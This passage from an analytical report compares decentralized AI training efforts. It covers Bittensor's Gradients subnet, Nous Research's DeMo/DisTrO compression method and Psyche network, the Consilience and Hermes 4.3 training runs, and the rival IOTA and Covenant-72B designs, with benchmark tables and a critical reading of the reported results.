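Gradients, on Subnet 56, also pays for fine-tuning but appears to be a separate design. Its main purpose is to serve customers, who upload data and pick a model. Several miners fine-tune that model, and the customer gets the best result. Prices run from about $100 for a small model to $500 for one with 70 billion parameters, according to a profile of the subnet, also titled *Gradients*.

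At first, loss on held-out data made up 70 percent of a model's score, and loss on synthetic examples made up the other 30 percent. The best miner on a task got three points, each miner in the bottom quarter lost one point, and the rest got zero.

Unlike Subnet 6, Gradients has published a comparison with outside services. It appears in *Gradients*, a paper by Christopher Subia-Waud of Rayon Labs, the company that runs the subnet. The comparison covers 180 fine-tuning tasks, including translation, code, mathematics and image generation, on models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Gradients reached a lower loss than Hugging Face's AutoTrain in 82.8 percent of comparisons and beat Together AI, Databricks and Google Cloud every time. The average improvement over AutoTrain was 11.8 percent.

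Some of the evidence for the perfect scores is limited. Databricks withdrew its fine-tuning options midway through the experiments, and Google charged more than $10,000 for a single large run, which restricted the number of tests there.

Gradients' 82.8 percent win rate against AutoTrain is no evidence that a typical miner trains better than AutoTrain, because Gradients used 8 to 25 training runs per task and kept the best. If eight miners and one rival were each equally likely to come first, the best of the eight would beat the rival eight times out of nine, or 89 percent of the time. Subia-Waud also appears to have compared the services on the same held-out data that validators used to pick the winner, which favors Gradients slightly.

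A fair comparison would give AutoTrain the same number of attempts or the same computing budget, though customers may not care, since they get the better model either way. Subia-Waud acknowledges the extra cost and says routine jobs may not justify it.

Subia-Waud also argued that miners did well because they kept their methods secret, and called this opacity "an essential feature". But soon afterwards, in July 2025, Rayon Labs introduced tournaments in which miners submit their training code for everyone to see, and by October these tournaments were entirely replacing the old system. The code runs on the main validator's computers with no internet access, so customers' data no longer goes to strangers. TAO Times also gave clients' trust as a reason for opening the code.

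Up to 32 miners enter each tournament, and the winner has to beat the reigning champion by 5 to 10 percent. Rayon Labs then publishes the code of the top two. Competitors can study their methods and apply them to other models, whereas a miner who downloaded the leading model on Subnet 6 did not get the method used to make it.

Rayon Labs wrote the rules, evaluated the product, and also runs the main validator, which scores the miners. Other validators can audit it by downloading the past week's results and recalculating the weights. The subnet has released a model under its own name, which Nous's contest never did. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Ecosystem Highlights of the Week* reports the release of Gradients Instruct 8B, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese open model Qwen 3 8B that improves on the original.

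## Nous's later training networks compared with the subnet

On Subnet 6, each miner trained a whole model alone and competed with the others, so each model had only one miner's computing power behind it. In Nous's next projects, many machines combined their computing power to train a single model. But machines that train the same model have to keep exchanging data, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for the usual way of doing this.

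In the usual method, each machine holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. At every step it computes a gradient, the list of changes to the parameters that would lower the loss. The machines average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. A gradient has one value per parameter, so for a model with 40 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per value, it is 80 GB. Sending that at 100 Mbit/s takes about 1.8 hours, and training takes thousands of steps. If each machine could send a thousandth as much, the transfer would take about 6 seconds.

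### How DeMo reduces the data

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe the method on which Nous built its later work. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous wrote the first version with Diederik Kingma, a co-founder of OpenAI. DeMo compresses the momentum, a running total of past gradients in which older ones slowly fade. Many training programs already keep such a total to smooth out noise. Each step works as follows:

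1. Each machine computes a gradient G on its own text and adds it to its own momentum: M ← βM + G. In most of the experiments β was 0.999. The machines do not average their momentum, so each one's total drifts away from the others'.
2. The machine cuts its momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. This rewrites a block's 4,096 numbers as the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns that add up to the block.
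3. It sends only the k strongest patterns from each block. With k = 8, that is one pattern in 512.
4. It subtracts what it sent from its momentum. The rest stays there and builds up over later steps.
5. The machines average the patterns they receive, reverse the transform and update their copies of the model. In the main algorithm they use only the sign of each resulting number, so the update moves every parameter up or down by the same amount.

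Suppose a pattern's strength grows by 1 at every step, and the weakest pattern a machine sends has a strength of 5. If we ignore the slow fading, the machine holds the pattern back for four steps and sends all 5 units on the fifth, so the delay loses no information. When machines didn't subtract what they had sent, they kept sending much the same patterns and the model learned less well. Subtracting only a fifth of what they had sent worked even better than subtracting all of it.

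With the transform, each wave pattern a machine sends affects a whole block of parameters. If the machine sent only its largest raw numbers instead, it would change just a few parameters at each step. In tests, the transform clearly lowered the loss.

In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues trained models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 Nvidia H100 chips. They compared DeMo with AdamW, a standard training method, which exchanged full gradients. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers on three common tests.

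| Model | Method | Sent per step | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | AdamW | 637 MB | 35 | 46 | 65 |
| 300M | DeMo, k = 8 | 7.5 MB | 38 | 47 | 67 |
| 1B | AdamW | 2,417 MB | 43 | 51 | 68 |
| 1B | DeMo, k = 16 | 55 MB | 47 | 53 | 70 |
| 1B | DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | 44 | 51 | 69 |
| 1B | DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | 41 | 52 | 69 |

DeMo with k = 2 sent about 350 times less data than AdamW and did at least as well on all three tests. But the scores probably overstate how well DeMo compares, because Peng and colleagues mostly used recommended settings for AdamW. Tuning it fully on runs this long would have taken too much compute. When they tuned AdamW thoroughly on shorter runs of the small model, it learned more than DeMo from the same number of updates. DeMo therefore seems to learn a little less per step while sending far less data.

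The table also covers only what each machine sends. Each machine has to download the patterns from all the others, so the saving on downloads shrinks as more machines join. With k = 32, a machine sends 128 times fewer numbers than usual, but with eight machines it receives only 16 times fewer. By the same arithmetic, with 64 machines it would receive half as many as usual. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend DeMo for linking a small number of data centers, whereas the popular picture is of thousands of volunteers with gaming computers.

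DisTrO is Nous's name for the family of methods that grew out of DeMo. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, Nous says DisTrO cuts the data sent at every step by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A later version sends only the sign of each pattern's strength, which Nous says cuts the data by a further factor of more than three. Combined with the 350-fold saving at k = 2, that would give a factor of about 1,000, so the lower figure is plausible, but the published DeMo results do not support the upper one.

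### How Psyche works

Psyche is the network Nous built to use DisTrO over the internet. In a public test in December 2024, Nous trained a model with 15 billion parameters for more than 11,000 steps, adding machines during the run. Sending the full gradients for that many steps over a 100 Mbit/s connection would take about 300 days, or about 7 hours if the amount of data were cut 1,000-fold. The test used professional data centers, with computing power from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster.

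In April 2025 Nous raised $50 million, almost all of it from the crypto investment firm Paradigm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025). The deal valued the company's future token at $1 billion. Nous Research dates the Psyche network to 14 May 2025.

A program on the Solana blockchain, which has no connection with Bittensor's, coordinates the training. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the program keeps the list of participants, moves a run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers that decide which machine trains on which text. The training results are far too large for a blockchain, so the machines send them directly to each other. They compute the next step while exchanging the results of the previous one, so they apply each update one step late.

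A run consists of blocks of perhaps 500 steps, and machines can join or leave between blocks. A machine that joins first downloads the latest copy of the model. If a machine stops responding, the others report it, the Solana program removes it, and the network goes back to train on the missed text. Nous wanted owners of idle machines to be able to withdraw them at short notice for better-paying work.

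Some participants, chosen at random, act as witnesses and record whose results arrived. Their records show that a machine delivered something, but not that it did the work properly. To check the work, a second machine has to repeat it and the two results have to be compared. They never match exactly, because rounding errors differ between machines and, under DisTrO, the copies of the model also differ slightly. Nous therefore has to set a limit on how far the results may differ. A strict limit would reject honest participants, while a loose one would let an attacker gradually push the model in some direction. Nous had a theoretical scheme for this but called a practical version "still an open problem".

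At first, Nous admitted only operators it had screened, and planned to open the network to everyone over time. It also promised incentives to graphics card owners but gave no rates or terms. Malhotra described contributing idle computers "less as a donation but more as a transaction". There is no record that Psyche has paid anyone.

### Consilience and Hermes 4.3

The first big run on Psyche was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous planned to train from scratch on 20 trillion tokens of web text and code. The run completed a small part of that training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) lists 1.2 trillion tokens for the version tested in the paper, or 6 percent of the plan. The Psyche Foundation's model list on Hugging Face shows that this version was last updated on 14 August 2025.

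That version scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, slightly below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. It did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, although INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, had a quarter of the parameters and slightly less training text. Lidin and colleagues were building a rival model, but they tested the public versions of all the models with the same software.

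The low scores may be due to the training data and the shortened run rather than to Psyche. Nous had chosen the data for breadth and left out a final stage on higher-quality text, although it knew this stage would raise benchmark scores. It wanted to release the raw model first and a version with that stage afterwards. The run also stopped long before its planned end. Consilience showed that Psyche could keep a model of this size training over the internet, but not that the resulting model was good.

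Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced a move "from provability to performance". Nous called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run to date and described it as a successful test, but did not explain why it had ended so far short of 20 trillion tokens. Psyche would now train several models in parallel, starting with small experiments to find the best mix of data. The Psyche Foundation's list from that autumn includes six such 4-billion-parameter models, most of them days old.

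Nous also used Psyche to train a new Hermes model and compared it directly with a centrally trained version. According to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous fine-tuned the same 36-billion-parameter model twice, once in the traditional way with AdamW and once on Psyche with DisTrO. The Psyche run used 24 nodes in various data centers and processed 144,000 tokens a second. The nodes did all their communication while computing, so it added no time. Nous reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests and that earlier runs had given similar results.

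This is the best evidence that Nous's method works for a real product. It is weaker evidence that DisTrO is better than AdamW, because two single runs can differ by chance and the result depends on how well Nous tuned each method. Nous also published the centrally trained version, so others can compare the two models.

With Hermes 4.3, Nous returned to the task of Subnet 6, improving an open model that another company had paid to train. Nous had previously depended on Meta for such models, but this one came from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Quesnelle had wanted joint training so that Nous would no longer depend on other companies' models, and Consilience was the attempt to do without them.

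### Psyche and Hermes Agent in 2026

Psyche has been much less visible since then. No later post on the Nous Research blog has Psyche in its title or summary, although several cover faster ways to train models. Nous has not announced that it is ending the network, and it is unclear how much training still happens there.

The company's main product in 2026 is Hermes Agent, released in February, an open-source assistant that remembers projects and writes reusable skills for itself. Users choose which model it runs on, so it does not depend on Nous's own models. Nous Research's job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer, Evals* introduces the company as the creator of Hermes Agent and mentions DisTrO second.

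Nous's funding has also shifted toward the agent. In October 2026 Nous raised $90 million for Hermes for Businesses, a company version of the agent (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund M12, and the Wall Street Journal put the valuation at $1.5 billion. Nous says people have copied the agent's code more than 24 million times and estimates that it accounts for about 2.5 percent of the world's token use. Paradigm's investment eighteen months earlier had been a bet on decentralized training, but Dina's report on the new round does not mention Psyche.

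### What changed between the subnet and Psyche

| | Subnet 6 | Psyche |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Each miner fine-tunes a whole model alone | Many machines train one model together |
| Checking | Validators measure the loss of finished models | Witnesses confirm delivery; no practical check of quality at launch |
| Payment | TAO for the best models | Incentives promised, no payments on record |
| Entry | Open to strangers | Operators screened by Nous, at least at first |
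| Control | Nous wrote the rules; large TAO holders influenced budget and scores | Nous chose the main models and data; a program on Solana ran the steps |

Most of these differences follow from the first one. On Subnet 6, a bad entry lost without harming the others. In joint training, every contribution goes into the shared model, so a careless or hostile participant can damage everyone's work. Until Nous could check contributions reliably, it had good reason to admit only operators it trusted.

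Psyche was therefore less open than the subnet in one important respect, even though Nous presented Psyche as a way for anyone to help build AI. The subnet let strangers in and paid the winners but could not combine their computing power.

### Joint training on Bittensor

Nous could in principle have pursued joint training on Bittensor. Bittensor's developers had mentioned plans for it when they presented Subnet 6 in February 2024. Others later did pursue it. In July 2025 Macrocosmos described a joint-training design for Subnet 9, the contest for models trained from scratch. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) faults the old design for requiring every miner to have enough hardware for an entire model, which limited the size of the models, and for giving nearly all the reward to the winner, which encouraged miners to hoard improvements.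 The first criticism applies equally to Subnet 6, and the second probably does too, if Nous kept Subnet 9's steep rewards.

IOTA divides a model by its layers. Each miner holds a few layers, receives intermediate results from the miners before it and passes its own results on. A miner needs much less memory than under DisTrO, where every participant must hold the whole model. But the intermediate results are also large, and Quinque and colleagues report compressing them by up to 128 times in early tests.

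Miners earn a fixed amount for each piece of training they complete, and the credit expires after a set time. They gain nothing by holding work back. To catch cheats, validators secretly pick a miner, repeat part of its work and compare the results.

This kind of checking works only if every miner follows the same procedure. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that miners cannot invent better training methods, whereas on Subnet 6 they could use any method. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns the layers and decides when miners combine their work. IOTA avoids the waste of whole-model competition but gives up the freedom to experiment, which was that competition's main attraction.

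Covenant AI went further with joint training on Subnet 3. In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues presented Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants did not need approval to join, and at least 70 contributed, with an average of about 17 in each round. Each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which in practice limited the run to well-equipped companies.

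The team's answer to the checking problem resembles the scoring on Subnet 6. A validator measures the shared model's loss on a small sample of text, applies one participant's update and measures the loss again. The more the update lowers the loss, the better the participant's score. The validator also compares the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. If the update helps more on the other text, the participant probably copied someone else's work, so the validator gives it a negative score. To save time, the validator tests only some of the participants in each round and keeps a running ranking. It also scales the updates so that no single one can dominate.

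Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6 percent, below Llama 2's 84.3. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was not close to the best open models of 2026, but it was far better than Consilience. Part of its lead over Consilience must come from the data, because Covenant AI did include a final training stage on higher-quality text, with instructions, code and mathematics.

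Like DeMo, the team's training method, SparseLoCo, cuts large tables of numbers into 64 × 64 blocks, sends only the largest values in each and carries the rest forward. But it doesn't use the cosine transform, and it keeps the unsent remainder in a separate store instead of in the momentum. The biggest difference is that participants train alone for 30 steps before they exchange anything, an approach taken from an older method called DiLoCo. Each exchange is more than 146 times smaller than a full one, and because exchanges happen only every 30 steps, the total data sent falls by a factor of over 4,000. The machines spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of training.

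Lidin and colleagues mention DeMo only as the method behind Consilience and do not credit it as a source for their own method. The shared features may reflect Nous's influence, but sending only the largest values and saving the rest for later both predate DeMo.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, accusing the network of being centrally controlled. Lui and Sun's figures on the concentration of stake make the general concern credible, but they cover an earlier period and cannot establish whether this accusation is correct. Nothing links the dispute to Nous, which had given up Subnet 6 more than a year and a half earlier.
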